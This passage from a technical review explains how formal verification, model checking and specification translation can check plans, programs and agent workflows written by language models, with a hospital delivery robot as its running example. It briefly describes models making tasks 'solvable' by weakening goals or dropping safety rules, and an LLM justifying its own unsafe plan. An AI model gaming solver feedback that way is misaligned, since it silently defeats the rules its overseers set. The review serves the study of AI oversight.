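A fast verifier may track only the range of each number. It finds that *h*₁ and *h*₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so the output could be as high as 0.4. This is a false alarm, because *h*₁ and *h*₂ cannot both be 1 for the same distance. If the verifier splits the distances at half a metre and analyses the halves separately, the output is at most −0.1 in each half, which proves the property. Such methods are sound but incomplete, so they may fail to approve a safe network.

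Exact methods avoid false alarms by considering how each unit behaves. A unit that computes max(0, *z*) outputs either *z* or zero, so a network with 100 such units has up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of behaviors. A good verifier can rule out most of them early, but according to the survey, the worst-case work still grows exponentially with the number of such units.

Even a complete proof about single decisions does not make the robot safe. If the robot needs 2 metres to brake, it can still hit an obstacle even though its network never commands it to drive forward within 1 metre of one. The verifier therefore has to analyse the network together with the robot's motion over many steps. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) studies policies that must reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. For networks built from units like those above, the exact problem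 can be written as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Researchers often use sound but incomplete methods here too, because solving the exact problem takes so much computing time. The paper therefore looks for policies that such methods can verify, instead of only analysing networks that are already trained.

If the MDP is small enough, a simpler option is to run the network once in every state, record the chosen actions in a table and certify the resulting policy with the Bellman inequalities. The amount of work then depends mainly on the number of states rather than the network's size. Ten sensor readings with ten possible levels each give ten billion states, a hundred times as many as in the largest tasks that Kohlen and colleagues tested.

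## Checking a language model's plan against safety rules

A language model is a neural network, but it is far too large for the exact methods that can verify a robot's small controller. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models that Corrêa and colleagues tested, has 671 billion parameters. Researchers therefore check the plans it writes instead of verifying the model.

### How often the plans are right

Until recently, most plans written by language models were wrong. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. Claude 3 Opus did better on Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, solving 356 of 600 tasks without seeing an example. When the researchers disguised the names of actions and objects, it solved none. They concluded that language models probably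 retrieve approximate plans from memory instead of planning.

That conclusion no longer fits the best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well on Corrêa and colleagues' tasks when random strings replaced all the names. Its reasoning text shows that it recognised some domains from their structure, so memory may have helped there. But in the four domains it never recognised, it lost only 7 of 141 tasks when the names were random. The models also wrote several valid plans of more than 200 steps, including one by GPT-5 with 1,729.

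Reliability varies greatly between domains. The table compares Gemini 3.1 Pro with Scorpion Maidu, the strongest classical planner in the test, on five of the eight domains.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Solved by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Solved by Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|
| Spanner | 45 | 30 |
| Childsnack | 44 | 23 |
| Miconic | 36 | 45 |
| Rovers | 16 | 31 |
| Sokoban | 15 | 22 |

A hospital therefore cannot infer from an overall average how often the model would fail on its own deliveries.

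Success rates are higher on PlanBench, a common benchmark with much smaller tasks. Its Blocksworld tasks have at most 5 blocks, while those of Corrêa and colleagues have up to 477. On four sets of PlanBench tasks, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports an average success rate of about 97% for Gemini 3 Flash and 76.6% for the smaller GPT-5-mini. A planning system based on PDDL raised GPT-5-mini's rate to 91.6% but barely changed Gemini 3 Flash's. Even with a 97% success rate, a robot making 100 deliveries a day would receive about three faulty plans.

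### From a plan to a state graph

A validator would catch those faulty plans, but it would accept the robot's isolation-room plan, which delivers the medicine and breaks the hospital's rule. Model checking can detect the violation. It starts from a state graph, or Kripke structure, which consists of a finite set of states, one or more initial states, arrows for the possible steps, and a label on each state that lists the facts true there. The isolation-room plan gives five states:

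| State | Robot | Medicine | Rule broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | in pharmacy | in pharmacy | no |
| s₁ | in pharmacy | with robot | no |
| s₂ | in isolation room | with robot | yes |
| s₃ | on ward | with robot | no |
| s₄ | on ward | delivered | no |

An arrow leads from each state to the next. The last state also has an arrow to itself, because LTL formulas normally describe endless runs.

The rule is G ¬(robot in isolation room ∧ robot carries medicine), so the model checker looks for a path from s₀ to a state in which both facts hold. It finds s₂ and returns the path s₀, s₁, s₂ as a counterexample. The path shows the robot picking up the medicine and then taking it into the isolation room. The graph of the lift plan also has five states, but none of them breaks the rule.

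Bounded model checking finds the same counterexample with a SAT solver. For a path of *k* steps through states *x*₀ to *x*ₖ, it builds the formula

Start(*x*₀) ∧ Step(*x*₀, *x*₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(*x*ₖ₋₁, *x*ₖ) ∧ Violation(*x*₀, …, *x*ₖ).

This formula resembles that of a SAT-based planner, with a violation in place of the goal. For the isolation-room plan, the formula has no solution when *k* is 0 or 1. When *k* is 2, the solution is the counterexample. A search up to *k* rules out only violations within *k* steps, but four steps cover this plan.

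A validator would be enough for the hospital to check one fixed plan against a rule about single states. The plan's graph is a straight line, and the validator already computes every state on it, so it could test the rule at each one. Model checking becomes more useful when a rule concerns the order of events, or when the graph branches because the robot reacts to what it finds.

### When a language model writes the graph

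Many plans exist only as English text, with no formal domain model from which a program could compute the states. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had a language model write the state graph. They used PlanBench's plan verification task, which gives an English description of the environment, the goal and a plan, and asks whether the plan is valid. The translation has four parts:

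- Each fact becomes a true-or-false variable.
- The described situation becomes the initial state.
- Each action becomes a change of variables that happens only if its preconditions hold.
- An extra variable counts the stages of the plan, so that the actions happen in order.

The language model also writes the goal as an LTL formula, F(goal), where F means "eventually". The model checker NuSMV then checks whether the formula holds in the graph. The experiment therefore tested validity, although the same method could check safety rules.

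With GPT-5, the method reached an F1 score of 96.3%. This score combines precision, the share of accepted plans that are valid, with recall, the share of valid plans that the method accepts. It excludes the 6.87% of cases in which the method gave no verdict, mainly because NuSMV could not read GPT-5's output. Ramani and colleagues also asked each language model to judge the plans directly, without a state graph. The fourth column below, calculated from their figures, counts a missing verdict as a failure.

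| Model and method | No verdict | Accuracy when there is a verdict | Correct verdicts among all plans | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, state graph | 34.61% | 52.06% | 34% | 51.48% |
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 0% | 80.37% | 80% | 79.95% |
| GPT-5, state graph | 6.87% | 95.89% | 89% | 96.30% |
| GPT-5, direct judgement | 0% | 99.59% | almost 100% | 99.65% |

Both models did better without the formal step, and GPT-5 took about three times as long with it. The dangerous error, accepting an invalid plan, was also slightly more common with the state graph. With it, 0.56% of accepted plans were invalid, compared with 0.35% under direct judgement. The experiment used only one prompt design and low reasoning effort for GPT-5, so a better translation might close the gap.

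Ramani and colleagues rightly argue that direct judgements lack formal guarantees, but their own guarantee applies to the graph that GPT-5 wrote, and nothing establishes that this graph matches the text. If GPT-5 omitted the fact that the robot still carries the medicine in s₂, NuSMV would correctly report that the graph obeys the hospital's rule. The researchers found some graphs that passed without fully reflecting the plan's intent.

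PlanBench's tasks come from formal planning domains, so an ordinary validator can already check these plans exactly, without a language model. The method could be more useful for plans that have no formal description, but then there is no formal model to check the translation against. A person can at least inspect the graph and any counterexample. Where a PDDL file exists, it is safer to compute the states from it and use the language model, if at all, only to translate the safety rule.

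### Generate, check and revise

A language model can try again after its plan is rejected. Kambhampati and colleagues propose a loop called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model suggests a plan and a set of external critics checks it. The critics might include a validator and a model checker. If any critic finds a problem, the language model receives that feedback and suggests another plan.

Suppose the hospital's language model first generates the isolation-room plan. The validator accepts it, but the model checker returns the path to s₂. The language model then generates the lift plan, both critics accept it, and the loop ends.

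If every critic is sound, every plan that leaves the loop is valid and obeys the rules, however poor the language model is. The loop may not find a plan, though, because the model may never produce one that works. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, 15 attempts would find a valid plan with probability 1 − 0.88¹⁵, or about 85%. Real attempts are not independent, and more attempts may not help on a task that is too hard for the model. The loop also cannot show that no plan exists, so if a broken lift makes the task impossible, the loop continues until someone stops it.

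When a language model plans badly, a larger share of the plans that an unsound critic accepts are invalid. Suppose a critic accepts all valid plans and 1% of invalid ones. If 12% of the suggested plans are valid, then out of 10,000 suggestions the critic accepts 1,200 valid plans and 88 invalid ones, so about 7% of the accepted plans are invalid. If 97% of suggestions are valid, the figure falls to about 0.03%. Precision measured on a benchmark therefore does not carry over to a planner that makes more mistakes.

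Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 had to colour graphs so that no two connected points shared a colour. Its results got worse when it criticised its own answers, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones. Language models have since become much better at recognising correct answers, at least on small tasks, as GPT-5's accuracy in judging PlanBench plans shows. The stronger reason to use an external critic is now that a language model's judgement, even when correct, doesn't prove that a plan is safe. Dantas and colleagues add that a model that generates an unsafe plan can also justify it when asked to criticise it.

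### Programs that react to their surroundings

A language model can also write a program that reads a robot's sensors and decides what to do next. Such a program can run in many ways, so model checking is more useful here than for a fixed plan. Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, had GPT-4o-mini write programs for several robots. An algorithm parses each program into a tree that shows how its commands fit together, then turns the tree into an automaton. It combines this automaton with every possible sequence of sensor readings, and a model checker searches the result.

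The algorithm builds the graph using fixed rules, so nobody has to trust a language model to write it. The algorithm can handle only program structures for which it has a rule. The proof also assumes that the sensors are right, so a verified program can still drive on if the camera misses a pedestrian.

In one test, a wheeled robot had to turn right at a junction under the rule G(pedestrian → X ¬drive), which means that whenever a pedestrian is present, the robot must not drive at the next step. One program stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without checking again for pedestrians. The model checker found that this program could break the rule if a second pedestrian appeared after the stop. Another program for the same task passed the check.

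A second robot had to fetch a backpack and was allowed to ask for help only if both a person and the backpack were in the room. In the counterexample, a person takes the backpack away and answers "no", and the robot then asks the next person about the backpack even though it is gone. Ordinary testing could easily miss this case.

#### Joining verified programs

Checking a long program takes a lot of computation, so Yang and colleagues offer a theorem for joining short ones. If two programs each obey a safety rule, and the transition between them never turns a permitted history into a forbidden one, the combined program obeys the rule too. The transition condition is necessary because one program could end just as a pedestrian appears, and the next could begin by driving.

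This works for the rules in the experiments, which concern a single step or two neighbouring steps. For rules that depend on a longer history, the theorem as stated is false. Suppose a robot that has been in the isolation room may never enter the ward. One program takes it into the isolation room and back to the corridor, and another takes it from the corridor to the ward. Each program obeys the rule on its own, but running the first and then the second breaks it, even though the transition from corridor to corridor is harmless after any permitted history. When checking the second program, a sound method would have to take into account that the robot has been in the isolation room.

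#### Training on programs that pass

Yang and colleagues also used the model checker to train GPT-4o-mini. They generated programs for driving tasks, kept 100 that obeyed all the rules and fine-tuned the model on them. Its programs then obeyed the driving rules nearly every time. On tasks for two other robots, the probability of obeying the rules rose by 30 percent on average. For the driving tasks, putting one good example in the prompt worked just as well, but someone has to be able to write that example.

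The training selects programs only by whether they follow the rules. All three driving rules forbid an action under some condition, so a program that does nothing satisfies them. Anyone who uses this method also needs to check that the programs complete their tasks.

### Workflows with a language model inside

Companies often place a language model inside a workflow that developers have fixed in advance. The workflow can be drawn as a graph in which each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool call, a choice between branches or a human approval. Nobody can predict exactly what the model will write, but the graph shows which steps can follow which. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automatically extracts this graph from workflows written in four common frameworks and checks it before deployment.

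In one of their examples, an agent sorts emails by urgency, drafts replies and sends them. A developer forgets to connect the draft step for ordinary emails to the send step, so replies to these emails are drafted but never sent. Tests with urgent emails would not reveal the problem. The tool finds it by looking for steps with no successor, and returns the path that leads there. Other checks find loops with no exit and tool steps that do not specify a tool.

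The basic check for human approval tests only whether the workflow contains a human step anywhere, so it would accept a workflow whose only human step is to approve something trivial. A stronger check removes all human steps from the workflow graph and tests whether a sensitive tool, such as one that deletes accounts, is still reachable from the start. If it is, some path reaches that tool without approval.

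To check rules about order, the tool records what has already happened in a small automaton. Suppose a person must review each draft before the agent writes the next one. The automaton starts in "clear", moves to "waiting" after a draft and returns to "clear" after a review. A second draft during "waiting" violates the rule. The tool searches pairs of workflow steps and automaton states. If urgent emails skip the review, the search reaches "send" while the automaton is still in "waiting", continues to the next email and finds the violation at its draft. The number of pairs is at most the number of steps times the number of states, so a 12-step workflow and a two-state automaton give at most 24 pairs.

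Among 18 test workflows, 5 (27%) had structural defects and 10 (55%) had no human approval step. Xavier and colleagues wrote these workflows themselves and deliberately included known mistakes, so the figures show that the tool can find defects but don't measure how common such defects are in practice. The reported precision of 0.75 implies that, of the ten workflows flagged for missing approval, only three were clear violations, one was a false positive and six were arguable.

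The tool can also make mistakes when it extracts the graph. In the LangGraph framework, it recognises a human step by the word "human" in the step's name. It would overlook a step called "manager_approval" and raise a false alarm. More dangerously, it could count a language-model call named "humanise_text" as human approval.

Even a correct graph does not help if the rule is wrong. One of the example policies is meant to require approval for deploying software, but it requires the approval to come after deployment, so a workflow that deploys first and asks for approval afterwards satisfies it.

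### Why state graphs grow

The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on artificial workflows with 5,000 steps, far more than the 5 to 12 steps in the test workflows. Model checking has only been applied to much shorter plans from language models. Dantas and colleagues report that current verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, whereas tasks in software engineering or web navigation can take from 50 to more than 500. Their survey cites different studies for this range in different places, so it is best read as a rough estimate. They found no study that model-checked plans for realistic long tasks.

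They attribute the limit to exponential growth in the number of states as the plan gets longer. But the number of states doesn't grow exponentially in a finished plan where every action has one outcome. A plan of 500 such actions passes through at most 501 states, and Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to validate a 1,729-step plan from GPT-5.

The number of possible runs multiplies with each step that has more than one outcome. If each of 30 steps has two possible outcomes, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible runs. Runs that reach the same state merge, which often keeps the state graph much smaller. Other moving agents multiply the number of states: two robots with 100 states each have 10,000 joint states, and three have a million. A complicated rule also adds work, because its automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, although most safety rules are short.

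For open-ended agents, Dantas and colleagues count about 100,000 possible continuations at each step, one for each token (word or word fragment) in a language model's vocabulary. A checker that works with actions instead of tokens has far fewer options to consider if the agent can only choose between ten tools with fixed inputs. But if the agent can also write any email or computer command, the possible actions are practically unlimited, and the checker has to group them into a few categories that matter for the rule.

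One proposal in the survey is to check only the risky parts of a long plan, such as payments or file deletions. Another is to divide the plan into segments, each guaranteeing the conditions that the next one assumes. In the isolation-room example, the second program would assume that the robot has never been in the isolation room. The first program could not guarantee this, so the check would correctly fail.

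These methods still need a plan or workflow before execution. According to Dantas and colleagues, most deployed agents choose each action only after seeing the result of the previous one. With such agents, a runtime monitor can check the next action, but not actions the language model has yet to propose.

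## Whether the model and the rules say what was meant

Every check described so far assumes that the domain model and the rules are correct. If either is wrong, a plan that nobody wants can pass with a correct proof. This can happen in three ways.

The domain model may misdescribe an action. Suppose the pharmacy door opens only after a pharmacist has signed for the medicine, but the robot's preconditions for leaving omit this requirement. A validator then accepts a plan that leaves the robot in front of a closed door.

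A rule may differ from what its author intended. The hospital's rule begins with G, which means "at every step". If its author mistakenly writes F, "eventually", the formula requires only one step at which the robot is not carrying medicine in the isolation room. The initial state already meets this requirement, so every plan passes, including the isolation-room plan.

Or nobody may have written the rule down, which is how the isolation-room plan came to be optimal. This fault is the hardest to find, because people can compare an action with what the robot does and try a formula on example plans, but they have nothing to test when a rule is missing.

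### Translating a request into a planning task

Few hospital staff can write PDDL. A language model could write it for them, and a classical planner could then solve the resulting task with its usual guarantees. These guarantees are of little use if the translation is wrong. Suppose the staff ask for medicine to be delivered to the ward and the language model writes the goal as "robot on ward". The planner can parse the file and solve the task, but the optimal plan sends the robot to the ward without the medicine.

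*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often language models get this translation right. The model receives an English description and the domain file, and must write the task file, which contains the objects, initial state and goal. Because the domain file is provided, the benchmark does not test whether a model can describe actions correctly. Its first version had 132,037 descriptions with reference files, drawn from Blocks World and Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms.

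Comparing the text of two files would not work, because many different files describe the same task. In the robot's task, for example, the goal could be "medicine delivered" or "medicine delivered and robot on ward". The robot can never leave the ward, so both goals describe the same reachable states. Zuo and colleagues' algorithm recognises such cases in three steps:

1. It turns each file into two graphs, one for the initial state and one for the goal. Objects and facts are nodes, and edges connect each fact to the objects it mentions.
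2. It adds to each goal every fact that holds in all reachable goal states. For the robot, this adds "robot on ward" to the shorter goal.
3. It joins the two graphs of each file and looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the joined graphs identical. The names of the objects therefore do not matter.

Some requests, such as "build a tower of three blocks", do not specify which blocks to use. For these, the algorithm compares the initial graphs and the goal graphs separately, so any choice of blocks counts as correct. Zuo and colleagues prove that the algorithm accepts two files exactly when they describe equivalent tasks. A comparison takes about 12 milliseconds on average. However, the second step needs a separate procedure for each domain, which limits how many domains the benchmark can cover.

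The paper first reported that 87.6% of GPT-4o's files were readable by a parser, 82.2% described a solvable task and 35.1% were correct. The authors later revised the benchmark, and Dantas and colleagues quote the revised figures of 96.1% readable and 24.8% correct. By those figures, about three quarters of the readable files described the wrong task. The best model trained specifically for this translation reached 34.2% correct.

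Dantas and colleagues summarise these results as a range of 24.8% to 34.2% for translations by language models, and conclude that specification is the bottleneck in verifying such models' plans. But the range comes from only two models, one general and one specially trained, both from 2024. It also covers only translations of task descriptions, so it does not measure how well language models translate safety rules.

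### What newer models do

Newer models still write some task files that are solvable but incorrect. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, had language models write task files and revise them after feedback. They accepted a file only if it was readable, it used the domain's vocabulary correctly, a planner found a plan for it, VAL accepted that plan, and a language model acting as critic found no mismatch between the file and the English text. The models had up to three attempts at each task.

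The researchers then compared the files with references that the system had not seen. Files often passed all the checks, but their agreement with the references varied more, especially for tasks with durations and numerical quantities. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 mini, and the researchers report the same pattern for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The set-up differs too much from Planetarium's to compare these results directly with the 24.8% figure.

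Some of the disagreement may not reflect errors. Rosa and colleagues had the full equivalence test for only three domains. For the others, they used a simpler comparison that ignores names and order but requires both files to list the same facts, so it would treat "medicine delivered" and "medicine delivered and robot on ward" as different goals.

In other respects, the experiment is easier than real use. For one of the benchmarks, a program generated the English descriptions from the reference files, so the descriptions contain the facts the translator needs. A nurse writing a description would probably leave out anything that seems obvious.

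A hospital also has no reference file for a new request. It could compare two language models' translations of the request, but both models might make the same mistake.

Requiring a solvable task can also cause a correct file to be replaced with a wrong one. When the lift is out of service, the correct file has no plan, so this procedure would reject it and return it for revision. The easiest way to make the task solvable is to drop the isolation-room rule, and the critic might not detect the change. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) lists several ways a model can produce a solvable task that differs from the request: weakening the goal, omitting constraints, changing the types of objects or distorting the actions. If a system learns only from whether the planner succeeds, its training does not discourage these changes.

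When the language model also writes the domain model, the planner and the validator share the language model's mistakes. *PDDLCoder* (2026) describes a test that avoids this by executing the plan in a separately programmed simulation. If the language model omitted the condition that the pharmacist has to sign, the simulation would stop the robot at the door, provided someone had built that condition into it.

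### A formula about meatballs

Translating a rule into LTL can go wrong even when the rule is one short sentence. Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025), in *VeriPlan*, present a system that checks GPT-4's plans for everyday tasks against rules in the user's request. A language model sorts each rule into a category, such as "sequential order", and fills in an LTL template for that category. One of the printed examples is the rule that nobody may cook the meatballs until the ingredients are mixed. With shortened names, its formula is

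G (¬brown U mix).

The expression *p* U *q* holds at a step if *q* holds at that step or a later one, and *p* holds at every step until then. Suppose "mix" is true only during the mixing step and "brown" only during the browning step. The table shows whether ¬brown U mix holds at each step of the correct plan, "mix, then brown".

| Step | mix | brown | ¬brown U mix from this step on |
|---|---|---|---|
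| 1 | true | false | true, because the cook is mixing now |
| 2 | false | true | false, because the cook is browning and not mixing |

The G in front requires the expression to hold at both steps, so the printed formula rejects the correct plan. Without the G, the expression only has to hold at step 1, and ¬brown U mix accepts the plan.

Both versions reject the wrong plan, "brown, then mix", because the expression is already false at step 1. The shorter formula therefore gives the right answer for both plans. The version with the G rejects every plan that mixes and browns in separate steps, whatever their order, but accepts a plan that only mixes and so makes no dinner.

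The printed formula would be right if "mix" meant "the ingredients are mixed" and stayed true after the mixing step, because the expression would then also hold at step 2. But the variable's full name in the template is "mixingMeatballIngredients", which sounds like an activity. Whether an LTL formula is correct thus depends on what its variables mean, and the state graph is the only information a model checker receives about that.

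Even without the G, the formula requires more than the sentence does, because U requires the mixing to happen eventually. A menu without meatballs would therefore break the rule. The formula (¬brown U mix) ∨ G ¬brown also accepts plans in which nobody browns any meatballs.

A rule that rejects every sensible plan will at least attract attention. Another of the printed examples errs in the more dangerous direction. A counsellor has to escort three family members, P2, P3 and P4, from a waiting room to a counselling room, one at a time. Because of conflicts in the family, P3 must not be left alone with P2 or with P4. The template has the form

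¬(P3 is waiting with P2 or with P4) U (everyone is in the waiting room).

Everyone is in the waiting room at the start, so the right-hand side holds immediately and the formula is satisfied before anyone moves. The counsellor could take P4 first, leave P2 and P3 together, and still pass the check. A formula that expresses the rule for this room is

G ((P3 waiting ∧ (P2 waiting ∨ P4 waiting)) → counsellor waiting).

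The counselling room needs a matching formula. In Lee and colleagues' system, a language model also translates the LTL formula into the notation of the model checker PRISM. This step might correct an error in the template or introduce another.

### Ways to catch a mistranslation

VeriPlan translates each formal rule back into plain English and asks the user to confirm it. This can reveal that the system has confused two people or left out half a sentence. But a language model also writes the English version, and it may describe what the rule was probably meant to express instead of what the formula means. For example, a natural paraphrase of G (¬brown U mix) is "do not brown the meatballs until they are mixed". The user would confirm this because it is the intended rule, and the error in the formula would remain.

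Example plans are a better test. If a program shows that the formula rejects the plan "mix, then brown", anyone who can cook will see the mistake, although users may not notice subtler ones. The examples have to include a case that the formula gets wrong.

Clarification dialogues deal with ambiguity in the request itself. Dantas and colleagues describe two systems, NL2Spec and ClarifySTL, that ask the user what an unclear requirement means. For example, the sentence beside the waiting-room formula, "P2 and P3 cannot be left alone", could mean that neither may be alone or that they may not be together without the counsellor. One question would settle this, but the system has to detect the ambiguity first. Even with these dialogues, errors persist for unfamiliar or ambiguous requirements.

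A long requirement can also be split into shorter ones that are easier to translate. For the rule "the robot may carry medicine through the isolation room only if the lift is out of service and a nurse has approved", a system could translate the ban, the lift condition and the approval separately. Each translation could be correct but the combination wrong, for instance if it allows the nurse to approve after the robot has entered. According to Dantas and colleagues, splitting reduces errors without eliminating them, and no study they reviewed achieved an error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks.

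None of these methods reliably finds a rule that nobody mentioned. VeriPlan extracts its rules from the user's prompt, so the model checker doesn't check for a precaution that the user takes for granted and leaves out. Dantas and colleagues judge that automatic methods for deriving safety rules from regulations or from examples of correct behaviour are still at an early stage.

### Checking the domain model

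A model checker can also search a domain model for unsafe behaviour before any planner uses it. The result covers every plan for a task instead of a single one. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, point out that checking whether the actions can ever lead to an unsafe state produces false alarms, because the check includes action sequences that no planner would return.

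One example comes from a study of a planning model for a science mission. The planner had to schedule five activities that produce data and two that consume it, with a buffer that held only four blocks of data. The model checker reported an error in a schedule that put both data-consuming activities first, so the buffer filled up and the fifth data-producing activity did not fit. This was a false alarm, because a planner that has to schedule all five would never return that schedule. Designers who respond to false alarms may restrict the model unnecessarily and rule out plans they need.

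Shrinah and Eder therefore look only for sequences that break the safety property *p* and also reach the goal *g*. They give the model checker the formula

*p*′ = ¬(F ¬*p* ∧ F *g*).

A counterexample to *p*′ is a run in which *p* is false at some step and *g* is true at some step. If none exists, every run that reaches the goal obeys *p* throughout. They also change the model so that no action is applicable once the goal holds, because a planner stops there.

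Shrinah and Eder's main example is a diver who has to photograph a location in an underwater cave and return to the surface. Each swim between neighbouring locations uses one oxygen tank, and so does taking a photograph. The diver can surface only at the entrance. The safety property is that the diver must never be beyond the entrance without a full tank, either carried or stored at the diver's current location. They ran four versions of the check.

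| A counterexample must… | Counterexample found |
|---|---|
| break the safety property | The diver takes one tank, swims to the location and is stranded. |
| also include the photograph | The diver takes two tanks, swims to the location, takes the photograph and is stranded. |
| also include the return to the surface | The diver takes four tanks, completes the task, then dives again and is stranded. |
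| do all this before the actions stop at the goal | none |

The first sequence achieves nothing, and the third continues after the task is complete, so a planner with the full goal would return neither. The second is harmless only because the real goal includes surfacing. If someone asked for a photograph and forgot to include surfacing in the goal, the second sequence would be a valid plan, and a planner that returns the shortest valid plan would strand the diver.

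For the hospital robot, the same check finds a real problem, because it returns the isolation-room plan as a counterexample. Once the hospital adds the rule to the preconditions for entering the room, no counterexample remains, so the hospital knows that every plan for this delivery obeys the rule, whichever planner produces it.

#### What the check leaves open

The result holds for one initial state and one goal, so the hospital has to repeat the check for other deliveries. Shrinah and Eder expect this to be manageable where only a few kinds of goal occur. In their experiments, they limited the models to about a million states each to stay within 10 GB of memory. Their method examined more states than the ordinary check when a violation could occur before the goal, because it had to continue from the violation to the goal. It examined fewer when there was no violation, because it could stop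 at the goal. They did not verify the translation from PDDL into the input language of the model checker Spin, so a mistake there could invalidate the result.

Shrinah and Eder claim that their method returns only valid counterexamples, which by their definition contain no shorter sequence that reaches the goal. Their proof does not establish this. Suppose the isolation room were a dead end next to the pharmacy, and the robot were forbidden to enter it at all. The robot could go in, come back, collect the medicine and deliver it by lift. The model checker could return this run because it breaks the rule and reaches the goal, even though the robot could skip the isolation room and still deliver the medicine. This mistake can cause a false alarm, but it cannot make the method miss an unsafe plan.

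This matters when a language model writes the plans, because its plans may well include unnecessary detours. It may also return a plan that never reaches the goal or one that continues after reaching it, and the check covers neither. A validator can reject plans that never reach the goal, and a program can cut off those that continue past it at the first goal state. Any plan that remains is one of the runs the model checker has examined.

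Nor would the check reveal that the pharmacist has to sign for the medicine, because neither the actions nor the safety property mention it.

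## What non-expert users can and cannot check

Few people understand both the hospital and formal models. A nurse could tell the modellers that the pharmacist has to sign for the medicine, but few nurses can read a domain model and see that this rule is missing. A planning specialist can read the formula G ¬(robot in isolation room ∧ robot carries medicine) without knowing why the room matters, and a patient's relative may have neither kind of knowledge.

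One argument for independent checks is that they can stand in for the expertise a non-expert user lacks. An expert can inspect a plan and catch errors before anyone acts on it, but a non-expert has to take the plan on trust. This argument assumes that non-experts overlook errors in plans and that they can manage the work the check leaves to them.

### How often people notice a flawed plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge an assistant's plans. The analysis covered 248 people, recruited online, who used an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo. For each of six everyday tasks, the assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were correct and three were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. Some could edit the plans first, but 127 saw them unchanged. The table,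 calculated from the published results, shows how many of those 127 trusted each plan. The last column shows how often the assistant got the right result when nobody intervened.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct results without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | flawed | 84% | 78% |
| Television repair | flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Alarm setting | correct | 95% | 95% |
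| Flight booking | correct | 86% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, participants trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones, so their approval gave almost no information about whether a plan was right.

The credit card figures show that trusting a flawed plan was not always unreasonable. He et al. counted any plan below their top rating as flawed, and the assistant often completed the task despite small gaps. Trust was more clearly misplaced in the currency task, where the user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars but the plan put both exchanges into one step. The assistant performs only one action per step, as a tutorial had explained, so it always left one exchange out. Even after watching the assistant work, about half of the participants who could not intervene trusted the result. A validator whose goal included both exchanges would have rejected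 any plan that made only one.

The trip to Japan failed even though the plan was correct. The assistant usually chose an unsuitable itinerary while carrying out the plan, and no check of the plan alone would have prevented that.

Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate. Only about one in eight participants who could edit the currency plan ended up with both exchanges. Editing also made the three correct plans worse on average. For the alarm task, correct results fell from 95% to 75% when participants could edit the plan but not intervene later. Editing increased mental demand and frustration too. A hospital that adds a screen asking staff to review each plan may therefore increase their workload and make the plans worse.

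The study used an old model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and paid participants only five pence extra for each good plan or correct result. It also did not test experts, so it does not show how much better they would have done. Participants' experience with language models had a correlation of only 0.05 with well-placed trust in plans, but that does not show whether knowledge of the subject, such as currency trading or hospital deliveries, would have helped.

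### What the check takes over

The user no longer has to judge whether a plan works or obeys the rules, which these participants did badly, because a validator and a model checker test both.

The user, or someone acting for the user, still has to decide whether the goal and rules are right and whether the description fits the situation. For the hospital robot, this is less work than following a plan of two hundred steps. But a wrong rule affects every delivery the system checks against it, not just the one delivery endangered when a nurse overlooks an error in a plan.

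It would make sense for pharmacists and infection-control staff to settle the permanent rules once, with a specialist who can explain what the formulas allow. The nurse would then only state what to deliver and confirm facts such as whether the lift is working. A patient's relative should not have to approve an infection-control rule, however clearly the screen displays it.

### Reading and writing formal rules

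Many researchers have assumed without testing that people can read formal specifications well enough to check an autonomous system. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers that claimed specifications in temporal logic were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than their own authors.

They then ran such a test with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid. A specification restricted what the blue team could do. It was written in signal temporal logic (STL), which resembles LTL but can also express time limits and numerical conditions. Participants had to choose between three answers:

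- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins the game.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and still loses.

On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random would give about 33%, and always answering "valid" would give about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

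Most errors were in the dangerous direction, because participants did well on valid specifications and badly on those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues compared right answers with wrong ones using Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. The result was 0.82 for valid specifications and −1.12 for those that allowed a loss. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect.

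Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped there. A nurse could make the same mistake with the hospital's rules. If the isolation-room rule is missing, the remaining rules still allow the lift plan. Someone who thinks of that plan may conclude that the rules are fine without checking whether they also allow a plan that nobody wants.

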